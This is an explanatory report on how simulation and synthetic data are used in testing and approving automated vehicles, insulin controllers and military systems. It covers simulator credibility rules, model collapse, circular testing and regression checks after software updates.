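Both sets of rules require a safety case, which the law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and road trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Simulation covers combinations of conditions that would take too long to stage, track tests show what the real vehicle does in dangerous situations, and road trials expose it to situations the engineers never thought of.

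Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that, under the January 2026 draft, the manufacturer has to show that its track and road tests are credible too. This is reasonable, because a track test is also partly a model. If a foam pedestrian reflects radar more strongly than a person does, a car that stops for the dummy may still hit a person.

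The rules set no minimum accuracy for a simulator. Elliot London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, writes that makers must document its scope, assumptions, limits and numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The quality must be in proportion to the risk. London says there is no threshold because a simulator's accuracy depends so much on how its users configure it that a single figure would mean little. This explanation is plausible, though London works for rFpro, which sells simulators and would benefit from stricter demands.

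### What the maker has to document

The original text of a 2022 European Union regulation on fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, includes a criticality assessment for simulation tools. This assessment is based on how much the simulated results influence the driving system and how badly a safety error could hurt people. The outcome determines whether a tool needs a full credibility assessment, may need one at the assessor's discretion, or needs none.

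The maker then verifies the program, which includes estimating its numerical errors. Suppose a simulator advances the braking car in steps of 0.05 seconds and assumes the car keeps the speed it had at the start of each step until that step ends. If the car brakes from 20 m/s, the simulator will overstate the braking distance by about half a metre. Halving the step halves the error, so the maker can estimate the error by running the same case with smaller and smaller steps.

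A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter most. In the earlier example, a car at 20 m/s with a detection range of 50 metres, a friction coefficient of 0.64 and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds stops 8.1 metres short of the pedestrian. Making each input 10% worse reduces that distance as follows:

| Input made 10% worse | Distance lost |
|---|---|
| Detection range | 5.0 m |
| Friction | 3.5 m |
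| Reaction time | 1.0 m |

The maker should therefore take most care over the simulated camera and fog, which determine the detection range.

Validation compares the simulator with reality, using measures such as detection rates, speeds or the moment when braking begins. The maker chooses the measures and how closely they have to agree, and must justify that tolerance for the purpose of the test. The maker also has to estimate how uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure affects the results, and add a safety margin where necessary. For example, if simulated stopping distances could be wrong by 3 metres, the maker might count a run as a pass only if the car stops with more than 3 metres to spare.

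All this goes into a "simulation handbook", along with records of software versions and operator training. The assessment ends by defining the simulator's own operating envelope, meaning the conditions in which it can support approval. The European Commission (2026) amended the regulation in March, including the annex that contains these rules.

### Confirmatory tests

Authorities can also check a maker's evidence by running their own confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of an explanation the European Commission proposed in April 2026, these tests can be inside, at the edge of or outside the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). Suppose a robotaxi's ODD includes fog with visibility down to 50 metres. At 100 metres, the assessor would check that it drives normally. At 50 metres, it should still cope, though with a smaller safety margin. At 30 metres, it should recognise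 that it has left its ODD and stop safely.

The assessor may run these tests in simulation, but only within the simulator's scope and capability. This limit matters most outside the ODD, where the maker may have done little validation. A simulator validated only at visibilities of 50 metres and above cannot show what the robotaxi would do at 30 metres, so that test would have to be run on a track or in a fog chamber.

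In the same month, SAE International proposed that assessors could ask the maker for further scenarios and that confirmatory tests should check the accuracy of the maker's own testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Real-world tests would be an exception because nobody can repeat them exactly.

Confirmatory tests are a spot check. If 5% of the maker's reported passes are wrong, ten tests chosen at random have a 40% chance of including at least one. Assessors can improve those odds by choosing cases where the simulator predicts a narrow pass, since small errors are most likely to change the verdict there.

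The official guidance on applying the rules may come about two months after Regulation 185 is due to take effect. The UN forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Qualifying the simulator itself

Authorities in different countries could still judge the same simulator differently. ISO published ISO/PAS 34506:2026 in autumn 2026 to give them a common method. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes it as the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, requires less consensus than a full standard, so ISO can issue it faster.

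The scheme covers how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. For the fog simulator, performance would mean how closely simulated detection ranges match real ones. The development process matters because a simulator that performs well today may not do so after a careless update. Usage matters because even an accurate simulator gives misleading results if a tester sets the visibility to a value for which nobody has validated it.

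A vehicle tested in a qualified simulator must still meet the requirements of Regulation 185 to be approved. Qualifying the simulator also does not show that the maker has chosen the right scenarios, which is a separate part of the safety case.

### An insulin controller without animal trials

Medicine has the clearest example of a regulator accepting simulation in place of a whole stage of testing. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. An automated controller reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and sets how much insulin a pump delivers. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, so a new controller would normally have had to work in animals before developers could try it on people.

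In January 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. To build its model, researchers had given meals containing tracers to 204 people without diabetes and measured how quickly glucose entered and left their blood. They fitted differential equations to the measurements, then adapted the equations to type 1 diabetes. The simulator had 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), each with different parameters. In each cycle, a simulated sensor gives the controller an imperfect glucose reading, the controller chooses an insulin dose, and the equations calculate how the patient's glucose changes until the next reading.

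The substitution worked partly because the controller only receives a series of glucose readings and returns a series of doses, so nobody has to simulate streets, faces or weather. Physiologists also understood the main processes well enough to write equations for them, and had measurements from people to fit those equations.

Animal testing was not a very demanding standard either. A diabetic dog is only a model of a human patient, and a few laboratory animals cannot represent how much patients differ. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL in one person and by 100 in another. Two units would bring the first person's glucose from 200 mg/dL to a healthy 100, but would make the second person's dangerously low. A simulator can test a controller on hundreds of such differences in an afternoon.

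A good result also allowed the developers to begin only a small trial, in which doctors watched the patients and could step in. In the terms of the FDA's later guidance, the simulator had a strong influence on the decision, but medical supervision reduced the harm an error could do. Using the same results to approve the controller for unsupervised use at home would have required far more evidence.

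Boris Kovatchev and co-workers, who developed the simulator, wrote in 2009 that simulation could rule out bad controllers and test stable ones in extreme situations, but could not guarantee that a controller would perform well in people. Human trials still had to show that the controller worked with real bodies, sensors and pumps. In an early trial with 20 adults, automated control reduced nighttime episodes of low blood sugar from 23 to 5.

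Trials also had to cover ordinary life over a much longer period. The original simulator, for instance, kept a patient's sensitivity to insulin constant through the day, and its developers added daily variation in a version published in 2018. In 2019, researchers reported a six-month trial in which 168 people took part, testing a controller developed from the Virginia work. Users' time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. One person using the controller developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. A blocked infusion tube can cause ketoacidosis however good the dosing algorithm is, and a model of metabolism alone would not show the blockage.

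### Accreditation in US defence

The US Department of Defense accredits simulations, which means it officially decides that a model and its data are acceptable for a specific purpose. A flight simulator accredited for training pilots would therefore need a new accreditation before anyone used it to judge a weapon. Verification and validation supply the evidence for each decision.

Testers can use an accredited simulation to run trials that are impossible on a real range, as they did with the F-35 fighter. American test ranges could not reproduce the dense air defences the aircraft might meet in a war, so testers had pilots fly 64 trials in the Joint Simulation Environment, which combines real F-35 software with simulated aircraft, missiles and radars. The aircraft's formal operational test, which also included real flights, began in December 2018, but building and validating the simulation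 took so long that the simulated trials did not finish until September 2023. The Pentagon approved full-rate production the following March.

Simulation could only supplement the flights, because under US law an assessment based exclusively on modelling or simulation does not count as operational testing. Operational testing has to show how a weapon performs with ordinary military users in realistic conditions. The regulator's problem is harder here than with insulin, because nobody can validate the whole simulation against a war. Testers can compare the simulated aircraft with flight tests and individual threats with intelligence data, but an enemy may behave in ways that neither the tests nor the data cover.

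The Joint Simulation Environment represents a type of aircraft rather than one particular aircraft, so it is not a digital twin. The Pentagon's operational test office has reported that digital twins had not yet supported operational testing.

### What simulation can replace

UN rules let simulation replace some physical tests of driver-assistance systems. According to *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026), Regulations 152 (automatic emergency braking), 157 (automated lane keeping) and 171 (driver assistance) accept virtual tests if the maker validates them against physical tests at the same facility. Regulation 171, as published on EUR-Lex, has an annex on the credibility of virtual tests.

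Countries are now discussing whether to extend virtual testing to other vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), most participants at a workshop in May 2026 wanted to base the extension on the new self-driving rules rather than on Regulation 152. They wanted virtual testing to remain an alternative to physical testing, but had not yet agreed on safety margins and levels of credibility.

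The substitutions differ mainly in which real tests remain:

| Field | What simulation can replace | What must still be real |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Some approval tests | Tests that validate the simulation |
| Self-driving vehicles | Many of the maker's tests of combinations of conditions | Track tests and road trials |
| Insulin controllers | Animal trials | Human trials |
| US weapons | Trials that ranges cannot stage | Operational testing with real equipment and users |

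No new system in these cases enters unrestricted use on the basis of simulation alone. The insulin simulator replaced the largest part of a testing programme, but at an early stage, where later trials would catch its mistakes. Robotaxi approval comes closer to the end of the process, so a simulator error is more likely to reach the public.

### Reliance on the maker's own evidence

The maker usually builds the simulator, validates it and decides which results to submit. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". This risk is greatest in the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly acts after release, as it did before some of Waymo's recalls. Under Regulation 185, an authority must approve the vehicle before release.

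The problem remains after approval. Under the original EU text, authorities "may" carry out physical tests of the complete simulator but don't have to. They are also not allowed to replace the maker's judgement of its simulation team's expertise with their own.

Regulators can fairly point out that the maker has the software, the data and the engineers, and that no authority could afford to rebuild every company's simulator. An authority can instead audit the records, run confirmatory tests and require incident reports after release. These checks depend on staff who can recognise a weak validation, and the May workshop listed auditing skills among the unresolved issues. The Pentagon's operational test office has an independent role of this kind, but in May 2025 the defense secretary ordered its staff cut to 46, about half the previous number.

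One inexpensive safeguard would be to require the maker to predict the results of confirmatory tests. The authority would choose the cases, and the maker would submit its simulated results before anyone ran the physical tests, so it could not tune its simulator to match the physical results.

### Simulators made of many models

A driving simulator combines separate models of the weather, sensors, vehicle and traffic. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) argues that the EU rules and four other approaches to credibility were designed for single models, and that extending them to a combination of models raises unsolved problems.

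In the braking example, suppose the maker validates its models separately and allows each an error of 10%. If the real detection range is 10% shorter than the simulated one, the car still stops 3.1 metres from the pedestrian. It also stops in time if only the friction is 10% lower, or only the reaction time 10% longer. If all three are wrong at once, the car loses 9.5 metres and hits the pedestrian, even though every model is within its tolerance.

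The EU rules partly address this objection. They allow validation of the integrated system and require the maker to carry uncertainties through the whole toolchain, but they let the maker choose the method. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* describes the rules as general and qualitative, and calls for more objective evidence of how each model affects the integrated system.

### Learned world models

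The rules fit a simulator built from equations better than a learned world model. The EU text suggests comparing a program's results with exact solutions, but no exact solution exists for a video of a flooded street. An engineer can lower the friction in an equation by 10% to see what changes, but a world model may have no such number to adjust. The FDA's guidance leaves out stand-alone machine-learning models. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a driving-software company that contributed to ISO/PAS 34506, told Highways News that the company hoped the specification would develop to cover the latest simulation methods.

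World models can easily meet some of the requirements. The EU rules require testers to be able to repeat a random simulation exactly, which they can usually do with a world model by fixing its random seed and using the same hardware and software. They can also compare its results with those of real tests, however it produces its images. The UN rules do not exclude world models, because they specify what the maker has to show, not how to build a simulator.

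Simulations of rare events are still difficult to validate because there are few real recordings to compare them with. Regulators could reasonably accept a world model as a way to find failures, since engineers can check those failures on a track. Passing a test in a tornado generated by the model is much weaker evidence, and it should carry little weight in an approval under the rule that simulation counts only within its validated range.

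## Synthetic data where real data are scarce

Developers have too few real recordings of tornadoes to train a driving program or to check a simulator against. They can fill such gaps with synthetic data from a simulator or generative model. An unrealistic image may still be useful for training, and testing the trained program on real images will show whether it was. But when the test uses synthetic images, those images are the evidence, so any error in them affects the result.

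### Why real data run short

Cameras rarely record some events. For *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) recorded 32 kilometres of driving through and around a German motorway work zone. People drew 227,399 boxes, frame by frame, around 6,044 objects, but these include only two cyclists by day and two pedestrians at night. The construction authority had to approve the filming, and the layout of such a site can change from week to week.

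Labelling is also expensive. Humnabadkar and colleagues report that drawing three-dimensional boxes around objects takes skilled workers and special tools, and that fewer than 10% of the driving datasets they surveyed combine these boxes with two-dimensional boxes and pixel-by-pixel outlines. Other situations, such as children running in front of cars, are too dangerous to stage for recording.

In medicine, privacy limits the data hospitals can share, and some conditions are rare. *CytoDiff* (2025), which generates images of blood cells, had as few as 16 real images of some cell types. In defence, secrecy also makes data scarce. Zurn and Arndt (2023), in *Using Digital Twins to Tame the Testing of AI/ML Systems*, discuss receivers that identify enemy radars. The recordings used to train them often have no labels, and engineers cannot always tell whether a signal came from an American, enemy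 or commercial transmitter. An enemy may also avoid using some signals until a war.

### Four ways to make substitutes

A program that draws a scene stores the position of every object in it, so it can label its own pictures. In *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes*, Zhu, Lin and Wu (2026) built village roads in a game engine. The engine drew each frame twice, once normally and once with a flat colour for each type of object, and a script put a box around each patch of colour. These labels can be wrong, because two scooters that overlap in the picture form one patch and would get one box.

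Rendering adds the information that the simulator's makers put in. Xie's team modelled more than 100 signs, barriers and other objects from the published road-work rules of six regions. This lets the simulator show American warning signs, which recordings of German motorways don't contain. The rules don't specify how dirty signs get or how carelessly workers place cones, so the makers have to guess.

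Domain randomisation varies a simulation so widely that real scenes look like one more variation to the network trained on it. If all simulated pedestrians appear at noon, the network may learn to detect them by their short shadows. Randomly changing the lighting, textures and positions makes shadows an unreliable clue, so the network has to use something else, such as body shape. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) cites several studies in which the technique improved results on real images.

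Randomisation adds no facts about the real world beyond the engineers' choice of what to vary and how far. Varying friction, for example, does not prepare a driverless car for a brake delay that the engineers did not think to vary. Wide ranges can also make a system too cautious. A car that has to cope with friction anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, and cannot tell the current value, must allow 68 metres to stop from 20 m/s, although it needs only 25.5 metres on a dry road with friction of 0.80.

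Synthetic data made by altering real recordings retain more real content. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, insert objects such as buses and traffic cones into real driving videos. Their program estimates the depth, surface angles and edges of the background, places a 3D model of the object in the scene, and uses a video-generating network to redraw everything with matching shadows and reflections. The street and traffic come from the recording, the object from the 3D model, and the shadows from what the network learned in training. However, the recorded drivers don't react to the inserted object.

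Generative models can produce whole scenes. Waymo's world model, for example, can generate a scene with an elephant because it learned from general videos. Those videos contain no lidar data, so the model presumably derives the elephant's lidar reflections from those of other objects. Lambertenghi and colleagues classify such output as synthetic even when the generator was trained on real measurements.

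A generator cannot supply a fact that is missing from both its training data and its makers' assumptions. Suppose a hospital has 50 scans of a rare tumour and trains a generator on them. The generator can change the tumour's position and the brightness of the scan, which may stop a classifier from memorising the 50 originals. But if the tumour also takes a form that none of the 50 scans shows, the generator has no information about it.

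*Beyond Real Data* (2025) tested how much the quality of the generator matters, using a standard set of small photographs. Adding more generated images made a classifier more accurate when they were close to the real ones, but when they were further away, the benefit levelled off or accuracy fell. The generator had learned from real photographs that the classifier never saw, so part of the gain may have come from that extra real data.

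### A racing drone trained in a corrected simulator

A small amount of real data can be very useful if engineers use it to correct the simulator. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) did this in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* with Swift, a drone that races through a course of gates using only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer.

Swift's control network first learned by trial and error in a simulation with 100 drones flying in parallel. It was rewarded for approaching the next gate and keeping it in view, and penalized for crashing. This training ran for 100 million steps and took 50 minutes on one workstation.

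The real drone then flew the track three times, for about 50 seconds in all, while an external system measured its true position. The team compared these flights with the simulation and found two kinds of error. The errors in the drone's estimates of its own position, speed and orientation varied randomly, so the team fitted a Gaussian process to them, the type of model used in boundary mapping, and drew many plausible error patterns from it. The errors in the simulated motion were mostly repeatable, and the team corrected them using the average error from the five most similar moments in the recordings. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained the network for another 20 million steps.

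Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions on the real track, including most of its races against each pilot. Its fastest time was half a second quicker than the best human time. A second round of real flights and corrections made almost no difference.

In addition to the 50 seconds of real data, the team had used flights on the same track to fit the simulator's aerodynamics. The corrections apply to one type of drone on one course, and Swift may fail if different lighting changes how the gates look.

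Kaufmann's team also compared Swift with a controller trained by domain randomisation. In simulations with realistic aerodynamics or position errors, the randomised controller could not finish a lap. This is weak evidence against randomisation because Swift had practised with the same model of position errors that the test used, and the researchers acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair. The other controllers improved when they were given that error model too, but only Swift reliably finished the course. The real races are much stronger evidence of Swift's ability because they took place outside the simulator.

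### Mixed data against real data alone

In most recent experiments, adding synthetic data to real data helped. Xie's team trained object detectors on real recordings of work zones and ordinary roads, then added a sample of frames from the CARLA simulator. On real test images, a camera-and-lidar detector's score rose from 81.3 to 85.0 out of 100 by day and from 82.8 to 87.7 at night. In a separate test with recorded drives, adding simulated data reduced the share of one driving program's planned paths that would have hit something from 2.14% to 1.17%. The share was 6.98% when the program was trained only on simulated drives.

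Robots can gain even more from synthetic data. In *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026), a robot trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded 52% of the time, and 86% of the time after about 1,500 simulated demonstrations were added. It improved most in conditions that the real demonstrations didn't cover. Basing the simulated world on the real one raised the success rate by 18 percentage points on average, and basing the simulated behaviour on real behaviour raised it by 10.

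Zhu and his co-authors found that synthetic data can also do harm. They trained 13 detectors on 4,200 real images of Chinese village roads, then repeated the training with 2,100 or 4,200 rendered images added. All the scores below, which run from 0 to 1, come from the same 517 real test images:

| Detector | Real images only | Half as many synthetic images added | Equal number added |
|---|---|---|---|
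| YOLO11m | 0.733 | 0.758 | 0.707 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.736 | 0.692 | 0.691 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.669 |

The paper recommends the middle option because it produced the highest single score, but it improved only five of the 13 detectors and made seven worse. With equal numbers of real and synthetic images, 12 of the 13 did worse than with real images alone. The real-only training ran on a different computer, which might explain some of the small differences. But training on the two mixed sets used the same computer, and 11 of the 13 detectors did worse with the larger share of synthetic images.

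*Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) suggests that such results may occur because a classifier learns to recognise where an image came from instead of signs of a tumour. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 healthy scans and 50 with tumours, and generates 4,950 more tumour scans to balance them. A classifier that detects only the generator's style, labelling synthetic scans as tumours and all others as healthy, would be right about 99.5% of its training images but miss every real tumour.

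Results elsewhere in medicine are mixed. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) supplemented 66,000 real chest X-rays with up to 565,000 synthetic ones, which improved results on most of the external datasets tested. In *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026), classifiers that detect blood clots in the lungs did slightly worse on one dataset and clearly worse on another after training on a mix of real and synthetic data. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) tried up to ten synthetic images of injuries for each real one and found that increasing the synthetic share did not reliably help.

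Some reported gains come from extra training rather than from the synthetic data. Zeng, Wu and their co-authors point out that developers often train a detector on synthetic images and then on real ones, but compare it with a detector that had only half as much training. When the team trained a detector on real images alone for the full time, it scored 38.4 out of 100, while detectors that used earlier generators scored between 35.4 and 38.1. Adding 420 of the team's own edited samples to 28,130 real ones gave 38.7, a gain too small to mean much by itself. At a higher image resolution, the edited samples still raised the score from 43.1 to 44.5 after three times the basic training.

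### Model collapse

The danger grows when generators train on other generators' output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the result model collapse. As each generation of models trains on data from the one before, the data become less and less like the original. Rare cases disappear first, and later the output loses most of its variety.

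Chance alone can cause this, even if every model copies its training data's proportions perfectly. Suppose one street image in 1,000 shows a pedestrian in a reflective jacket, and each generation trains on 1,000 images drawn from the previous one. The chance that the first set contains no such jacket is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Once the jackets are gone, they cannot reappear in a later generation. The chance that they have disappeared rises to about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. Real generators also make errors, which build up from one generation to the next. This is the worst kind of loss for testers, who usually generate data to get rare cases.

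Shumailov's team demonstrated the effect with a small language model, training each generation on text produced by the previous one. Performance got worse over the generations, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original text in each training set.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replies that collapse comes from replacing real data. If developers keep the real data and add each generation's output to it, the collapse does not happen. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises a simple mathematical model in which the error grows steadily with each generation when data are replaced, but stays below a fixed limit when they accumulate. In the street example, the original image of the jacket would stay in every training set but make up a shrinking share of it.

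A similar pattern appears with a single round of synthetic data. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) found that adding generated embryo images could improve a classifier, but replacing more than 60% of the real images with generated ones significantly reduced accuracy for every generator tested.

Synthetic data can do harm even when the real data are kept. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the reply to Shumailov, because an error can stay below a limit and still never fall as far as it would with real data alone. *Screening Collapse* adds that when a system first selects which measurements to use, accumulation works only if the selection keeps the ones that matter.

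Collapsed models can also appear to perform well when developers test them on synthetic data. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) found that models trained on generated medical text were more confident about synthetic text than their ability on real clinical text justified. The gap was 7.7-fold when 25% of the training text was real, and still 5.1-fold when 75% was real.

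### One simulator for both training and testing

A test becomes circular when the same simulator supplies both the training data and the test. Suppose a simulator draws every pedestrian with a slightly sharper outline than the background. One network learns to recognise people, and another learns to detect sharp outlines. Both find every simulated pedestrian, so they would score the same on any number of simulated tests, but only the first would work on a real road.

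Xie's team measured how large the effect can be. They trained a lidar-based detector entirely in CARLA and tested it both there and on real recordings. For comparison, they trained the same kind of detector on real work zones:

| Training data | Score in CARLA | Real road by day | Real road at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA only | 94.65 | 18.37 | 30.36 |
| Real work zones only | Not reported | 79.40 | 81.55 |

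The CARLA test used a simulated town that was not in the training data, so it can show whether the detector has memorised particular streets, but not whether it depends on how CARLA renders streets in general. The tests covered slightly different types of object, but this cannot explain a difference of more than 60 points.

Testing an AI system in the same simulator it was trained in makes false confidence more likely, because training reinforces any behavior that raises the score, including using features that exist only in the simulator.

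The same problem arises when the training data and the simulated tests omit the same effects. In the digital twin that Zurn and Arndt propose for the radar receiver, computed signals bypass the receiver's analogue electronics, which are hard to model. Both would therefore lack the noise and distortion from those electronics, and the network could pass every simulated test but fail when connected to a real receiver. Zurn and Arndt suggest adding the missing effects artificially, and their plan also includes training and testing with real hardware.

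When real data are scarce, researchers can end up testing circularly even if they know the risk. *CytoDiff* had so few real images of some cells that it included synthetic ones in its test sets. Classifiers trained only on synthetic images scored better than those trained on a mixture of real and synthetic images. The paper attributes this result partly to the overlap between training and test data.

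### Practical safeguards

The most important safeguard is a real test set that developers hold back before they build the generator. They should not use it to train or tune the generator, to decide how much synthetic data to add, or to choose between versions of the system. They can use a second set of real data for those decisions. Zhu's team compared 13 detectors with three mixtures each and used the test images to pick the best of the 39 results, so the winning score of 0.758 is probably a little too high.

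The test data should also come from different places, days or patients than the training data. Xie's team divided their recordings into short sections and assigned each whole section to either the training set or the test set. But all the recordings came from the same corridor of 6 to 7 kilometres, so the detectors were trained and tested on much of the same road. Their high scores are weak evidence of how they would perform in another work zone.

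Developers should compare any mixture of real and synthetic data with real data alone, using the same amount of training, and report results separately for rare conditions, because an average can hide a serious weakness. For example, with the smaller addition of synthetic images, RT-DETR-L scored 0.923 on cars in the Chinese village test but 0.024 on railings.

Several other precautions take little effort. Developers can add synthetic images to every category, so that a model cannot use a synthetic appearance to predict the category. They can label each file with its origin and keep the real originals, so that they can undo a bad mixture and avoid training new generators on the output of old ones. They can also check for synthetic images that nearly copy real ones. Reproducing a patient's scan defeats the purpose of using synthetic data to protect privacy, and reproducing a test image puts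 test data into the training set.

Testing in a second simulator helps, but simulators can share errors, so real evidence is still necessary. The amount of real evidence limits what anyone can claim. If a classifier correctly identifies all 16 real images of a rare cell, this supports a success rate of at least 83% with 95% confidence, and a million synthetic images would not raise that figure. Developers can train several copies of the classifier and leave different real images out of each, so that every image is tested once. For each copy, they also have to leave the same images out of the generator's training. If that is impractical, the 16 images are usually more useful for testing than for training, because synthetic images can at least partly replace them in training.

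## Testing systems that change after approval

An operating envelope applies to one version of a system, so the maker of the automatic brake has to find out after every retraining how much of the old envelope is still valid.

### Why a map of the envelope expires

Retraining can improve a system in some conditions and harm it in others. A detection network retrained on more night-time images may get better in the dark and worse in fog, because the same weights handle both. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, warns that performance could change significantly with every update, and that corrupted new data can reduce it. According to the study, most models do not learn in the field, but retraining one calls for regression testing, which means repeating old tests to check that what used to work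 still does.

The map goes out of date even when the software doesn't change. For example, new kinds of electric scooter appear on the roads, or a replacement windscreen slightly distorts the camera's view. In medicine, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* lists changes in patients, clinical practice and measurement conditions that gradually make a fixed model less accurate.

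People change their behaviour too. Drivers who trust an automatic brake may pay less attention. If the brake fails in one emergency out of 100 and its drivers get into twice as many emergencies, failures double even though the operating envelope hasn't changed. Pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always stop may step out closer to them than in any test.

So it is not safe to freeze the software instead of updating it, and in some fields it is not practical either. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) describe a "lifecycle paradox" in which armed forces buy hardware over decades, but its software and AI models have to change within days or hours.

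Testers can reuse part of the old evidence. A new detection network does not affect the tyres, so the braking formula still applies and testers only need to measure the detection range again, provided they are sure that nothing else changed. If the network now detects pedestrians at 45 metres instead of 50, the highest safe speed on the wet road falls from 22.1 to 20.8 m/s. If it also takes 0.1 seconds longer to process an image, the highest safe speed is 20.3 m/s, but a test of detection range alone would not reveal this further drop.

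### The update cycle

Testers usually begin by replaying the failures that prompted the update. This is worth doing even when the fix looks simple, since Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it. If the developers trained the new version on the same case, success in an exact replay is weak evidence that the fix works, so testers should also vary the speeds, positions and lighting.

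They then rerun the whole scenario library, the collection of simulated tests that earlier versions had to pass. Suppose it contains 10,000 scenarios:

| | New version passed | New version failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passed** | 9,420 | 80 |
| **Old version failed** | 180 | 320 |

An update may raise the pass rate from 95% to 96%, even though the new version fails 80 scenarios that the old one passed. If 60 of those involve pedestrians in fog, the maker should not release the new version. Some of the 80 failures may be due to chance, so testers repeat those scenarios before looking for a cause.

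In shadow mode, the new version runs on real cars and receives the real sensor data, but the old version keeps control. A computer records every moment when the two disagree. If 1,000 cars each drive 50 kilometres a day, and the new version would brake for no reason once every 100,000 kilometres, the first case should turn up in about two days. Shadow mode uses real roads, weather and traffic, so nobody has to model them. But it is an open-loop test, so it cannot show where the new version's own decisions would have led. To find out, engineers can load the moment of disagreement into a simulator and continue from there with the new version in control.

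The maker then releases the update to a small part of the fleet. If 100 cars drive 5,000 kilometres a day between them, they need 60 days without a single needless stop to show, with 95% confidence, that such stops happen no more than once every 100,000 kilometres. A thousand cars would need six days. The first cars should also be a fair sample of the fleet, because a trial in a dry city doesn't test how the update handles fog. Failures that occur once in ten million kilometres are unlikely to show up at this stage.

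Monitoring continues after full release, but slow drift is hard to detect. Suppose a diagnostic program's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, falls from 90% to 80%. A hospital that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm needs about 80 confirmed cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, which takes four months at 20 cases a month. Reports of individual accidents do not help much. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for governing medical AI after release, the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual degradation because it is not a reportable event.

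Engineers turn each new failure into a scenario and add it to the test library. Over the years, the library becomes a good record of past failures, but it doesn't represent ordinary use, so its pass rate can't be used to estimate how often the system will fail in operation.

### How missed regressions accumulate

No check catches everything. Suppose each harmful change has a 5% chance of passing. Over a few years the maker's engineers produce 20 harmful changes, mixed in with hundreds of good ones. The chance that at least one gets through is

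1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

This assumes that the misses are independent, so that missing one harmful change doesn't affect the chance of missing another. In practice, misses often share a cause. For example, if the simulator draws all clothing as matt cloth, the library will miss every change that worsens the detection of reflective jackets. In the extreme case where the check misses either all 20 changes or none, the chance that any gets through is only 5%, but then all 20 do. The average number that get through is one, the same as with independent misses.

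A second check that independently catches 95% of what the first one missed would cut the 64% to about 5%. Shadow mode can serve as that second check for common situations. It is much less useful for rare events, such as a child running into the road, which the library may also lack.

Harm can accumulate even if every check works as intended. If the rules allow each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, 20 updates could lower a success rate from 95% to 75% without any update breaking the rules. Testers should therefore compare each new version with both its predecessor and the originally approved version.

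### Systems that learn during use

An insulin controller that adjusts itself to its user every night has no finished version to put through this cycle. Before release, testers can examine the learning rule, which determines how the controller changes in response to data, and the bounds on what it may change, because both stay fixed.

Suppose a rule that adjusts a patient's insulin dose may change it by at most 2% a day and 20% in total. Testers can run simulated patients at 80% and 120% of their starting dose. If both are safe, and if too much and too little insulin are the only dangers, every dose in between should be safe too. With five adjustable settings, there are 32 combinations of extremes to test. Testers also need to run the rule itself for simulated months, with faulty sensors and meals that the patient forgot to enter, because the rule can swing back and forth between two settings,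 which may be unsafe even if each setting is safe when held constant.

*Toward a Run-to-Run Adaptive Artificial Pancreas*, a 2018 study by Toffanin, Visentin and colleagues, tested a rule of this kind on the Virginia and Padova simulator. The rule could adjust only the background insulin at night and the ratio of insulin to carbohydrate at meals, and its first priority was to reduce low blood sugar. Each virtual patient's response to insulin varied at random by up to 30%. After about two simulated months, time in the target range had risen by about 11% without an increase in low blood sugar. The virtual patients could not react to the improvement, as a real patient might by eating differently.

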